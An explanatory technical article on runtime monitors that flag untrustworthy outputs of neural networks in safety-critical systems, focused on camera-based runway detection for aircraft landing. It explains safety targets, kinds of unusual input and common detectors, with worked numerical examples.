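# Neural network monitors in aviation and other safety-critical uses: choosing, tuning and justifying a detector

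## What a neural network monitor is and why aircraft need one

A neural network monitor is software that runs alongside a deployed neural network and raises an alarm when the network's output should not be trusted. A pilot or another part of the aircraft can then discard that output and rely on something else. The monitor does not correct the output itself. Monitors are needed wherever a machine acts on a neural network's interpretation of sensor data, as in driverless cars, robotic surgery and aviation.

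The monitored network is the network that the monitor checks. The detector is the algorithm that gives each input a suspicion score. A detector becomes a monitor once an engineer has installed it in a system, set the score at which it raises an alarm, and connected that alarm to a response.

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical person choosing a monitor as an aviation engineer who has trained her own network on a proprietary dataset and has no particular interest in the theory of monitoring. The paper's software tool, also called Monitizer, offers her 19 detectors from the research literature. Typically none of them does well on every kind of unusual input, so she cannot simply choose the one with the best average performance.

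### The runway landing task

An aircraft can use a neural network to help work out its position during an approach. A camera photographs the view ahead, the network locates the runway in each image, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small object detector called YOLOv5-n to return a rectangle around the runway in each image, with a confidence value. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network that marks four points of the runway instead. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and for a typical approach and camera, an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated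 position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight.

The Swiss company Daedalean built and flew a system of this kind for light aircraft. In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) assessed for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) what the system's failures could cause. They rated each failure twice, once with the guidance displayed to a pilot and once with the aircraft landing itself.

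| Failure | Pilot uses the guidance | Aircraft lands itself |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guidance, detected | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong guidance, undetected | Major | Catastrophic |
| Loss of guidance, undetected | Minor | Hazardous |
| Loss of the monitoring function | Major | Catastrophic |
| Spurious alarms from the monitoring function | Minor | Minor |

Most of the case for a monitor is in the right-hand column. Wrong guidance can steer a sound aircraft into the ground if nothing detects it, but if it is detected, the aircraft can fly a missed approach or switch to another landing method.

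These ratings depend on their assumptions. The ratings for the pilot's display assume clear daylight, in which the pilot can see the runway and notice that the guidance is wrong. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was more cautious about the same system in the same advisory role. Its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* allows for failures up to Hazardous, one grade above Major, and for more severe failures if the system drives an autopilot.

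The mild rating for spurious alarms assumes that the aircraft has another way to land, which is not always true. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, studied a hypothetical network that keeps the aircraft's nose on the runway centreline after touchdown. They rated both misleading steering data and a complete loss of steering data as Catastrophic. An aircraft rolling along a runway at speed has no equivalent of a missed approach, so a monitor that cuts off the network's output there may cause a failure as severe as the one it was meant to prevent.

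### The target of one in a billion

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on safety assessment for transport aircraft, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would cause multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. The corresponding limits are 10⁻⁷ for Hazardous conditions and 10⁻⁵ for Major ones.

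The 10⁻⁹ belongs to the failure condition of the aircraft, and people often misread it as an accuracy requirement on the network. The failure condition here is something like "the aircraft follows wrong guidance into the ground", and a wrong output is only the first step towards it. Say the network produces dangerous outputs at a rate *r* per flight hour, the monitor misses a fraction *m* of them, and a fraction *c* of those gets past every later check. The catastrophe then occurs at a rate of

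*r* × *m* × *c*.

With *r* at one in a thousand, *m* × *c* must be at most one in a million. The fraction *m* must also be measured on the network's actual errors rather than averaged over all images, because a blurred image that causes the network to err may well cause the monitor to fail too.

The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic. Under its fail-safe design concept, engineers must assume that any single component will fail, however unlikely that is. By that reasoning, a network whose wrong output could crash the aircraft on its own is unacceptable no matter how accurate it is, so the design needs another safeguard between the network's output and the controls.

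### Why tests and proofs do not settle the matter

Engineers of conventional flight software write down what each part must do and trace the code back to those requirements. They cannot trace a neural network's behaviour this way, because the network learns it from data and nobody specifies it. Valentin and colleagues observe that, in practice, assurance is often reduced to measuring performance on images held back from training, which they consider insufficient. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, likewise states that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors.

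Testing falls far short of showing that a system meets the target. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To be 95% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁹, a test team would need about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying.

The gaps in a test set are a bigger problem than its size, and they are not random. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of aircraft positions into 1,000 cells and found that their training and validation images occupied about 700. The empty cells corresponded to positions that are dangerous to fly, such as very close to the runway and far off its axis. Pilots rarely collect images from these positions, but a lost aircraft might end up in one.

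A network can also test well and still perform badly in conditions the tests left out. Paul and colleagues report figures for a small network trained only on simulated afternoon images. Its squared error was 3.3 on afternoon test images and 3.9 on morning ones, but 68.9 on night images. Daytime tests alone would not have revealed this. Training on all four lighting conditions in the dataset reduced the night error to 15.7, still well above the 2.7 to 3.7 for the other conditions. Engineers can add night images to a dataset because they know to expect night. But Paul and colleagues expect the range of operating conditions to be unbounded for most practical purposes, so there is always a chance that a normal image, unlike any in training, will produce a wrong output.

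Errors are not always confined to rare cases. The runway detector of Dario and colleagues failed on about 20% of 2,212 ordinary test images, taken from 79 runways that were absent from its training set. The scoring was strict. The overlap between the predicted and true rectangles had to reach 70% of their combined area, and a single spurious rectangle made the whole image count as an error. The network was also small, and it was trained to illustrate a method, not for use on an aircraft.

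In 2024 Azeem and colleagues judged the obvious remedy, formal verification, to be extremely demanding and essentially infeasible for networks of practical size. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a network's output stays within bounds for every input in a stated set. To analyse the touchdown network with a verification tool called Marabou, its makers cropped each camera image, removed the colour and shrank it to 8 by 16 pixels, which left 128 numbers. By comparison, the Daedalean system takes colour images of 512 by 512 pixels, or about 786,000 numbers.

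Faster tools may overcome that obstacle but not the second one, which is that somebody must first define the set of inputs. Proofs usually cover images close to known ones. They may show that a road-sign network withstands some noise or rain, but not how it responds to a billboard showing an elephant, an example from Azeem and colleagues. Nobody has a formula that describes every picture of a runway a camera could take. A monitor avoids this problem because it only has to assess the image that has just arrived.

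### Three things a monitor can watch for

What should it judge the image against? Dario and colleagues distinguish three answers, which come from research communities that have worked largely apart.

The oldest answer is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions for which engineers designed the network. For runway detection, Dario and colleagues require clear daylight without fog or rain, a fully visible runway with its usual markings, and an aircraft inside the "landing cone" of exactly one runway. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway, at a vertical path angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side. It also limits roll, pitch and yaw. An aircraft approaching 6 degrees to the left is outside the ODD even if its camera images are clear.

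A second method compares the input with the training data. An input that resembles the training data is in-distribution (ID), and one that differs is out-of-distribution (OOD). It may differ in appearance, such as an overexposed or noisy image, or in content, such as an image of a kind of object absent from the training data. Balduzzi and colleagues noted that they still needed to collect images with desert backgrounds. For a network trained on their data, a desert airfield on a clear day would be OOD, even if the landing approach met every condition of the ODD.

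The third target is error by the network itself. An input is out-of-model-scope (OMS) if this particular network gives a wrong output on it, whether or not the input looks unusual. For example, the network might draw its rectangle around the taxiway beside the runway even though the day is clear, the aircraft is in the middle of the cone, the airfield is much like those in training, and the image is unremarkable.

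Each class can therefore occur without the others. The taxiway image is OMS only. The desert airfield is OOD only if the network still finds the runway, as networks often do on unfamiliar images. Real datasets can also contain inputs that violate only the ODD. Dario and colleagues took their images from LARD, a public collection of synthetic runway approaches, and found that only 64% of its 12,212 training images lay inside the landing cone. They discarded the rest before training. If they had kept them, an image from outside the cone could have resembled the training data and produced a correct output while still violating the ODD.

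Error is the target that affects safety most directly, and the other two are substitutes for it. Engineers use them because error is hard to observe in flight, where nobody has the correct answer to compare with the network's output. An ODD check is also useful because it usually consists of explicit rules on measured quantities, which engineers can verify and certify by established methods.

Papers don't use these terms consistently. Many published "OOD detectors" read values from inside the monitored network. Dario and colleagues would call them out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors, because an unusual internal value may come from an unusual image or from the network's own misreading, and the detector cannot tell which. Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" differently, for inputs in which the network has failed to pick out enough relevant features, such as runway edges.

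### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

Nearly all detectors reduce each input to a single number, the suspicion score. The monitor raises its alarm when this score reaches a set threshold. The example below applies a threshold of 0.50 to ten invented runway images.

| Image | Content | Network output | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clear day, one mile out | Correct | 0.05 | Accepted |
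| B | Clear day, two miles out | Correct | 0.10 | Accepted |
| C | Clear day, slight bank | Correct | 0.15 | Accepted |
| D | Clear day, low sun | Correct | 0.25 | Accepted |
| E | Clear day, taxiway beside runway | Wrong | 0.30 | Miss |
| F | Clear day, long shadows | Correct | 0.40 | Accepted |
| G | Overexposed image | Wrong | 0.60 | Error caught |
| H | Desert airfield | Correct | 0.70 | False alarm |
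| I | Badly blurred image | Wrong | 0.80 | Error caught |
| J | Heavy sensor noise | Wrong | 0.90 | Error caught |

A miss is an input that the network got wrong without an alarm, like image E. A false alarm is an alarm on an input that the network handled correctly, like image H. Moving the threshold trades one for the other. At 0.28 the monitor catches all four errors, at the price of false alarms on F and H. At 0.75 the false alarms disappear and the monitor misses both E and G. No threshold separates the correct outputs from the wrong ones completely, because their scores overlap. (Some tools turn the scale round. In Monitizer a low value signals trouble.)

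Researchers who want to compare detectors without choosing a threshold usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad input a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table has four wrong outputs and six correct ones, which make 24 pairs. Among the images with wrong outputs, E outscores four of the correct images, G outscores five, and I and J outscore all six. The wrong output therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

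The AUROC depends on which images the evaluator counts as bad. Suppose the evaluator wants to detect unusual images, and so counts G, H, I and J as bad and the six clear-day images as good. Every bad image now outscores every good one, and the AUROC is a perfect 1. The detector and its scores haven't changed, and it still misses the taxiway. An engineer reading a published AUROC should first find out whether the evaluator counted unfamiliar images or wrong outputs as bad.

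### Before, inside and after the network

A monitor's target largely determines where it runs relative to the network. A check on the ODD or on the image needs nothing from the network, so it can reject an input before the network processes it. Dario and colleagues arranged their monitors in series on this principle. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the landing cone. In flight, satellite navigation and inertial sensors could supply those values. The second monitor checks simple properties of the image, such as brightness.

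A monitor inside the network reads the intermediate values that the network computes. The third monitor in the series does this, using values from the last layer before the output. This requires access to the network's internals, which engineers have for their own networks but may not have for one delivered by a supplier.

A monitor placed after the network can check whether the output is plausible, for example whether the rectangle has a reasonable size and position, or whether the runway jumps about from one image to the next. It can also compare several outputs. The touchdown design of Paul and colleagues has three cameras, each with its own input filter and network, and the flight management system must announce a failure when all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Such comparisons become less reliable as the outputs become less independent. Three networks trained on the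 same data could make the same mistake, and their agreement would then look like confirmation.

Checks after the network also matter because later steps can introduce errors. When Daedalean flew its system in Florida in March 2021, the guidance was slightly inaccurate on the second of two flights because the runway database contained incorrect data. The software used this database to turn the network's output into a position. No monitor of the image or of the network's internal values could have caught the error. A comparison with an independent measure of position, such as GPS, might have caught it, but the system did not yet have a function to warn of wrong guidance.

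## How detectors turn an input into a suspicion score

Most detectors compute a suspicion score with fairly simple arithmetic. They differ in the numbers they use, which may be flight data, pixel values, values inside the monitored network, or the network's output. A detector that uses only flight data or pixel values provides no evidence of how the network processed the image.

### Rules on flight data

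The simplest detector ignores the image and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits of the landing cone. An engineer who wants a graded score can measure how far each value lies from the middle of its permitted range, divide by half the width of the range, and keep the largest result. A score above 1 means the aircraft is outside the cone. With the 4-degree lateral limit of Dario and colleagues, an aircraft 6 degrees to the left would score 1.5.

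Some rules need a quantity that no sensor measures directly. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for a German Aerospace Center (DLR) drone whose neural network looks for people on a landing site. The network is designed for heights of 20 to 50 metres above the ground, because people look smaller from higher up. The navigation system reports altitude above a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, so the software calculates the drone's height by subtracting the terrain elevation stored in a map, and an error in the map makes the calculated height wrong.

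Engineers can read and verify such rules line by line, but the rules can't check anything the sensors don't measure. The LARD images come with no weather information, so the rule check of Dario and colleagues covers the landing cone but not their requirement of clear conditions. A foggy image passes if the aircraft is within the cone. Camera-based landing is attractive partly because it can work without satellite navigation, and a cone check that relies on satellite navigation gives up part of that advantage.

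### Simple properties of the image

Torens and colleagues asked machine perception experts which image properties matter and chose four. The software scales each to a value between 0 and 1.

- **Brightness** is the mean grey level of the pixels, divided by the maximum of 255. Extreme values suggest under- or overexposure.
- **Saturation** is the mean strength of the colours, also divided by 255. Haze lowers it.
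- **Entropy** measures how widely the grey levels vary. If *p*(*i*) is the share of pixels with grey level *i*, the entropy is −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*), divided by its maximum of 8. Low contrast gives a low value.
- **Edge amount** is the share of pixels at which the brightness changes abruptly. A standard edge filter gives each pixel a value, and those at 25 or above count as edges.

The engineer computes all four properties for every training image and fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to each property. The engineer then reads the cut-offs from the curve, for example the values beyond which only 1% of training images should lie. Dario and colleagues use the same method for runway images and flag an image if any property falls outside its limits. If 1% is cut off at each end of all four properties, the detector could reject up to 8% of images that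 are just like the training data.

Checking each property against its own limit also misses unusual combinations. For example, the training images may include many dark images and many with abundant edges, but none with both. Torens and colleagues therefore also combine the properties in a single Mahalanobis distance, explained below.

A detector can miss a degraded image if it measures the wrong properties. When the DLR team put adhesive tape over the lens, brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. Only the edge amount revealed the blur, staying at or below 0.01 with the tape and at or above 0.1 without it.

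Dario and colleagues tested the check on artificially damaged runway images. With medium defocus blur, the runway network failed on 42% of the images, and the check rejected every image, including the 58% the network had handled correctly. With medium frosted-glass blur, the network failed on 39%, and the check caught only about one in six of those failures. This blur scatters pixels over short distances, which probably leaves the overall brightness and many of the edges in place.

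None of the four properties describes what the image contains, so a clear picture of a taxiway scores as normal. Some detectors try to account for content with an autoencoder, a second neural network that learns to compress training images and rebuild them. The score is the difference between the image and its reconstruction. Engineers must then justify the autoencoder too, since it is another learned component.

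### Confidence scores from the output

A network that sorts images into classes first computes one number per class, called a logit. Write *z*ₖ for the logit of class *k*. The softmax function turns the logits into positive values that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ).

The oldest detector in common use subtracts the largest of these values, the maximum softmax probability, from 1 to give a suspicion score of 1 − maxₖ *p*ₖ. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this detector as a baseline in 2017, and researchers still compare new detectors with it.

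The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2020, uses the same logits:

*E* = −*T* log Σₖ e^(*z*ₖ/*T*).

*T* is a constant called the temperature, often set to 1. A higher energy means a more suspicious input. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists about twenty scores, including these two, that are computed from a network's outputs or internal features.

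Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, whereas energy also depends on their level. An image with logits of 10 and 5 and another with logits of 2 and −3 both have a maximum softmax probability of 0.993, but their energies are about −10 and −2. The network responded much more weakly to the second image, perhaps because it contains few of the features the network learned in training, and only the energy score reflects this weaker response.

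Both scores inherit the network's overconfidence. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) points out that training does not teach a network to lower its confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Softmax makes this worse because the probabilities must add up to 1 even if no class fits, so a road-sign network has to classify the elephant as some kind of sign.

These formulas become almost trivial for a network that detects only runways. Softmax over a single class always equals 1, and the energy of a single logit is that logit with its sign reversed. That leaves the confidence value that the network attaches to each rectangle. Dario and colleagues already discard rectangles with a confidence below 0.695, so a monitor that thresholds the same value would do little more than move that cut-off.

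### Distance from the training data

The next family of detectors uses a feature vector *h*, the list of values in one of the network's last layers before the output. The engineer runs the training images through the trained network, records *h* for each, and later measures how far a new image's vector lies from the recorded ones.

The Mahalanobis distance summarises the training vectors by a mean *μ*ₖ for each class and a covariance matrix *S*, which describes how much the features vary and which of them rise and fall together. The score is

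*d*² = minₖ (*h* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*ₖ).

This is an ordinary squared distance adjusted for how much the training images vary in each direction. A deviation counts more in directions where they vary less.

The formula treats each class as a single oval cloud. If runways in bright sun form one cloud and runways at dusk another, the class mean may lie in the empty space between them. An image that lands there gets a score of nearly zero even though it resembles nothing in the training set. The covariance matrix can also be unreliable, because with several hundred features it has tens of thousands of entries, too many to estimate well from a small training set.

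Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about shape. The detector keeps the training vectors themselves and computes

*d* = ‖*h* − *h*₍ₖ₎‖,

where *h*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th closest of them. Engineers usually scale all vectors to the same length first. The monitor has to store the collection and search it for every image, which may be a burden on an aircraft's computer if the training set is large.

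Both formulas measure distance in feature space, so they cannot tell an unfamiliar image from a familiar one if the network maps both to the same values. They can also fail badly in unexpected ways. When Azeem and colleagues inverted the colours of handwritten digits, the nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0, meaning that it gave practically every inverted image a lower suspicion score than the normal ones. Mahalanobis distance had a perfect AUROC of 1 on the same test.

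### Boxes and Gaussian ranges

Box abstraction, which Henzinger and colleagues introduced, replaces distances with ranges. Building the monitor takes four steps.

1. Run the training images through the network and record the values of the neurons in a chosen layer.
2. Keep only the images that the network classified correctly, and sort them by class.
3. Within each class, group similar vectors into clusters.
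4. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every neuron.

The stored ranges form a box with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. In operation, the monitor checks whether the new vector lies in one of the boxes for the class the network predicted. If it lies in none, the monitor raises an alarm. The check is fast because it only compares each value with two bounds.

The monitor never rejects an image it was built from. If adding more images of the known classes no longer enlarged any box, every alarm would correctly indicate a wrong class, but nobody can confirm this for something as varied as views of runways. False alarms therefore occur, and Henzinger and colleagues distinguish two causes. A vector just outside a box suggests that the box is too tight, and the engineer can enlarge it, while a vector far outside suggests a gap in the training data.

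Misses occur because a box also covers combinations of values that never appeared in training. Clustering reduces this empty space by replacing one large box with several small ones. The number of clusters and the amount of enlargement are separate settings, so the detector has no single threshold. Azeem and colleagues therefore left it out of their AUROC comparison.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a version that stores only whether each neuron is on or off. On a traffic-sign dataset, this monitor raised an alarm on 4.58% of the images, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also stores patterns from misclassified images, so its monitor can return "uncertainty" as well as accept or reject.

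A Gaussian monitor stores the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's value over the training images and defines a normal range, such as within two standard deviations of the mean. The suspicion score is the number of neurons outside their range. One extreme training image can stretch a box a long way but has much less effect on a standard deviation. However, the Gaussian monitor is not guaranteed to accept every training image, as a box is. It also checks each neuron separately, like a single box, and ignores how neurons vary together.

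The internal monitor of Dario and colleagues is a box monitor, built from the rectangles that their runway network had drawn correctly. It did poorly on noisy images. With medium noise, the network failed on 60% of the images, but the monitor caught errors on fewer than 4%. One likely reason is that the network often found no runway in the noise, and without a rectangle the monitor has no values to compare with its boxes.

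### Three detectors and one image

In an invented example, a network decides whether a strip of tarmac is a runway or a taxiway. Its last hidden layer has two features. The first responds to the strip's left edge and the second to its right edge. The runway logit equals the first feature, and the taxiway logit equals 3 minus the second.

Four training images of runways gave the feature pairs (2, 2), (3, 4), (5, 4) and (6, 6). Taxiways lie far away and play no part here. The box runs from 2 to 6 for both features. The mean is (4, 4), the variances are 2.5 and 2, and the covariance is 2, which is high because the two edges tend to be strong or weak together. If *a* and *b* are the deviations of the two features from 4, the squared Mahalanobis distance works out as

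*d*² = 2*a*² − 4*ab* + 2.5*b*².

All four training images have a squared distance of exactly 2. Suppose the softmax detector raises an alarm when the probability is below 0.80, and the Mahalanobis detector raises one when the squared distance is above 6.

Now a new image arrives in which a shadow falls across the right edge, with features (5, 3).

- **Softmax** accepts it. The logits are 5 and 0, so the probability of a runway is 0.993.
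- **Mahalanobis** raises an alarm. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, the squared distance is 2 + 4 + 2.5 = 8.5.
- **The box** accepts it, because 5 and 3 both lie between 2 and 6.

Each value is ordinary on its own, but the combination of a strong left edge and a weaker right one is unusual. Only the Mahalanobis distance accounts for how the features normally vary together. A nearest-neighbour detector would probably accept the image too, because the image is 1 away from the training image at (5, 4), while the training images are all at least 2 apart.

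Other images reverse the pattern.

| Image | Features | Softmax probability | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow on the right edge | (5, 3) | 0.993, accepted | 8.5, alarm | Inside, accepted |
| Very sharp runway at close range | (6.5, 6.5) | 0.99995, accepted | 3.1, accepted | Outside, alarm |
| Faint, distant runway from the training set | (2, 2) | 0.73, alarm | 2.0, accepted | Inside, accepted |

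The sharp runway has a small Mahalanobis distance because it continues the trend of the training data, but the box flags it because it exceeds the highest value the box has stored. The box must accept the faint runway because it is a training image, but softmax flags it because it lies close to the boundary between runway and taxiway.

The numbers don't show which detector is right about the shadowed image. The Mahalanobis alarm is false if the strip is a runway, but if it is a taxiway with one bright edge, the other two detectors have missed an error.

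### When the output is a rectangle

Researchers designed most of these scores for classification, in which every image gets one label. An object detector produces around a thousand candidate rectangles and filters them, so a monitor has to link its score to the rectangles that remain. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) adapted the main families of scores in this way, and all of them worked with Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector. YOLOv8, from the family of fast detectors that engineers favour for real-time use, has no final layer whose features clearly belong to one predicted object, so the study could test only softmax, energy and one related score with it. The choice of network can therefore limit which scores a monitor can use. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) is part of a newer line of work on tests designed for predicted rectangles from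 the start.

A score attached to a rectangle can't flag a runway the network missed, because a missed runway has no rectangle. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses cases where an object detector misses a safety-critical object. In a landing system, even a simple rule helps. If the navigation data place the aircraft inside the landing cone but the network finds no runway, either the data or the network is wrong.

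Consistency checks apply similar reasoning to the rectangles that do appear. A runway 45 metres wide, seen from two nautical miles through a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, should be about 12 pixels wide (1,000 × 45 / 3,704), so a rectangle 60 pixels wide is implausible. Other checks look for rectangles that jump or disappear from one image to the next. These checks need no access to the network, but engineers have to design new ones for each application. They also miss any mistake that looks plausible, such as a steady rectangle around the parallel runway.

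An ensemble runs several separately trained networks on the same image and uses the spread of their answers as the suspicion score. For a runway corner, the spread could be the average squared distance between the individual predictions and their mean. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with only one trained network, running it several times and switching off a random selection of neurons each time. Both methods multiply the computing time, and neither detects a mistake that all the predictions share.

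### When the output is a set of runway corners

Networks that mark runway corners perform regression: they output coordinates rather than a class, so softmax and energy scores have no direct equivalent. Recent work instead estimates how far off each corner might be, or checks whether the corners are consistent with each other.

Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, a study led by Airbus researchers, took the first approach. They froze a trained network of the YOLO-Pose type and attached extra layers that read its internal features. For each corner, these layers predict a 2 × 2 covariance matrix *S*, which describes an ellipse around the marked point. If *r* is the difference between the true and the marked position, training minimises

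½ *r*ᵀ *S*⁻¹ *r* + ½ ln |*S*|.

The first term is large when the error is big and the ellipse is small. The second grows with the ellipse, which penalizes predicting enormous ellipses everywhere. A separate set of images is then used to correct the overall scale. The sum of the two variances in *S* works as a suspicion score, and the system can discard corners that score too high. It can also pass the uncertainty to the software that combines the camera with other navigation sensors. The extra layers add 4 to 16% to the computation.

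On ordinary approach images, the predicted ellipses matched the actual errors well. The match was worse after the software converted the corners into an aircraft position. Klushyn and colleagues attribute this partly to long range, where small errors in the image grow in a way their approximation doesn't capture. A more serious weakness appeared on a foggy approach to Charlotte, which was unlike anything in the training data. The network failed on several images, and the ellipses did not consistently reflect the failures. The extra layers had learned how large the errors are on images like those in training. Klushyn and colleagues conclude that such a system needs a separate check for unfamiliar conditions.

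The second approach is adapted from satellite navigation. A receiver with more satellites in view than it needs can test whether their signals agree, which is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Similarly, four runway corners give eight image coordinates, but the camera's position and orientation involve only six unknowns, so the software can test whether the corners are consistent. It finds the position and orientation that best fit the corners, calculates where the corners should then appear, and compares the result with the network's estimates. Differences that are large relative to the predicted uncertainty mean that the corners don't fit the known shape of the runway.

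*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applied this idea to landing and found that the check gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated. This is because one misplaced corner distorts the runway's outline, but if all four shift together, the result can still be the correct outline of a runway seen from a slightly different place. The aircraft's estimated position is then wrong even though the corners fit perfectly.

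Chan (2026), in *Detecting Pose Estimation Failures via Keypoint Self-Consistency*, trained a small classifier to recognise pose estimation failures. Its inputs are the distances between keypoints, the differences between their marked and expected positions, and the network's confidence in each keypoint. The test images showed partly hidden household objects, and an error of more than 5 degrees in estimated rotation counted as a failure. The classifier's average AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.66 for a threshold on the network's lowest confidence in any keypoint.

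Most of the improvement came from learning how to weigh the confidence values. The same kind of classifier reached 0.80 with those values alone, and the geometric measurements added the last 0.03. The method adds little time, taking 374 milliseconds per image instead of 330. It needs no hidden values, but it does need labelled examples of the network's failures. An accurate landing network may not produce many, and it is not yet known how well the method works with only four corners.

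### Looking for the features of a runway

Valentin and colleagues check whether the network has found the information its task requires in the image. Their landing network is a vision transformer, which divides each image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so they used dictionary learning to find 512 recurring patterns, or learned features. A combination of at most eight of these features reproduces each patch description fairly well.

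They then sorted the features by relevance. Their images came from two simulation or rendering tools and two satellite maps, which show the same kind of scene in different visual styles. A feature counts as content if it appears about equally often in all four sources, and as style if it appears mainly in some of them. They divided the two groups at the median, so each contains half the features by construction. Content features responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, while style features responded to textures and rendering artefacts. Content features accounted for about 82% of the network's reliance, as measured by the weights of its final layer and the strength of the features.

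The detector works on a summary of the patches to which the network paid most attention. It sets *a*ⱼ to 1 if feature *j* is present in the summary and to 0 if not, and computes the probability that the network has found enough to go on:

*p* = σ(*b* + Σⱼ *β*ⱼ*a*ⱼ).

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Valentin and colleagues required *b* to be zero or negative and every *β*ⱼ to be zero or positive. The trust score is therefore at most 0.5 when the detector finds no features, and each feature it finds can raise the score but never lower it. A penalty on the weights removed most features from the formula. With 34 of the 512 left, the AUROC was 0.96, and 78% of those 34 were content features.

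The test was artificial and probably easy. The good images were crops that contained the whole runway, and the bad ones were crops of the same pictures with all four corners outside the frame. The AUROC of 0.96 therefore measures how well the detector flags a missing runway, not how well it flags misplaced corners. About 64% of the images came from airports with parallel runways, and a network that marked the wrong runway would presumably still find edges, markings and tarmac, so the detector might not flag the error.

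Such an image is "out-of-model-scope" under Dario and colleagues' definition, because the output is wrong, but it may not be under Valentin and colleagues' definition, which considers only whether the necessary features are present.

Unlike a distance or a confidence value, the method can show an engineer which features were missing. It is less clear how much the sorting into content and style adds. A second network, which was not pretrained on general images, relied on content almost as much (80%), yet its average error was 7.4 pixels instead of 4.4. The method would also misclassify a trait as content if all four image sources shared it, such as clear skies. Valentin and colleagues have not yet tested whether the same features reappear when they retrain the network.

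### What each detector needs from the network

| Detector | What it reads in flight | What the engineer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Landing-cone rules | Position and attitude | The limits of the ODD |
| Image properties | The image | Training images |
| Maximum softmax probability | Class probabilities | Images for setting the threshold |
| Energy | Logits | Images for setting the threshold |
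| Mahalanobis, nearest neighbour, box, Gaussian | Values from a late layer | Training images and a way to record that layer |
| Ensemble | Outputs of several networks | Several training runs |
| Consistency of rectangles or corners | The final output | Runway dimensions, and for Chan's method labelled failures |
| Predicted corner uncertainty | Internal features | Images with the true corner positions |
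| Learned runway features | Descriptions of image patches | Images with and without a runway |

If a sealed network returns only rectangles, an engineer can use only the flight data, the image, and checks on the rectangles. Even a small difference in access can matter. For example, energy can't be computed from class probabilities, because softmax discards the overall level of the logits.

Nearly all of these detectors leave the monitored network unchanged. Klushyn and colleagues froze their network because any change to the predictions of a network that has already passed its tests may mean testing or certifying it again. Some detectors for object detection do change the network. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), for instance, adds artificial outliers during training, so an engineer has to choose it before the network is finished.

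## Why operators fit monitors to their own network and data

Most detectors read values from inside the monitored network, so an engineer cannot move one to another network unchanged. The means, covariances or boxes that a detector stores describe particular neurons, and after retraining the same neurons may respond to different things. The engineer can recompute the stored values and set a new threshold, but the detector that suited the old network may still do worse than others on the new one.

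### The same detectors on different networks

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured how much depends on this pairing. They took 56 image classifiers with the same architecture, ResNet-50, trained on the same images from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. Only the training procedures differed. They ran 21 detectors on each network with eight sets of unusual images and calculated how much each factor contributed to the differences in AUROC. The type of unusual image accounted for 34% of the variation. The combination of network and detector accounted for 21%, far more than either did on its own. When they excluded the hardest type of image, which all the detectors handled poorly, the combination's share rose to 33%.

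For example, ReAct, one of the 21 detectors, caps unusually large values in a late layer because unfamiliar images often produce such values in a network trained in the standard way. Newer training procedures, such as blending two images into one, change the pattern of these values, so ReAct loses much of its advantage.

A more accurate network is not necessarily easier to monitor. Detection improved with network accuracy up to the level of the standard ResNet-50, which classifies 76% of ImageNet images correctly, and then declined slightly. Retraining a runway network could therefore help it find more runways but make its monitor less effective.

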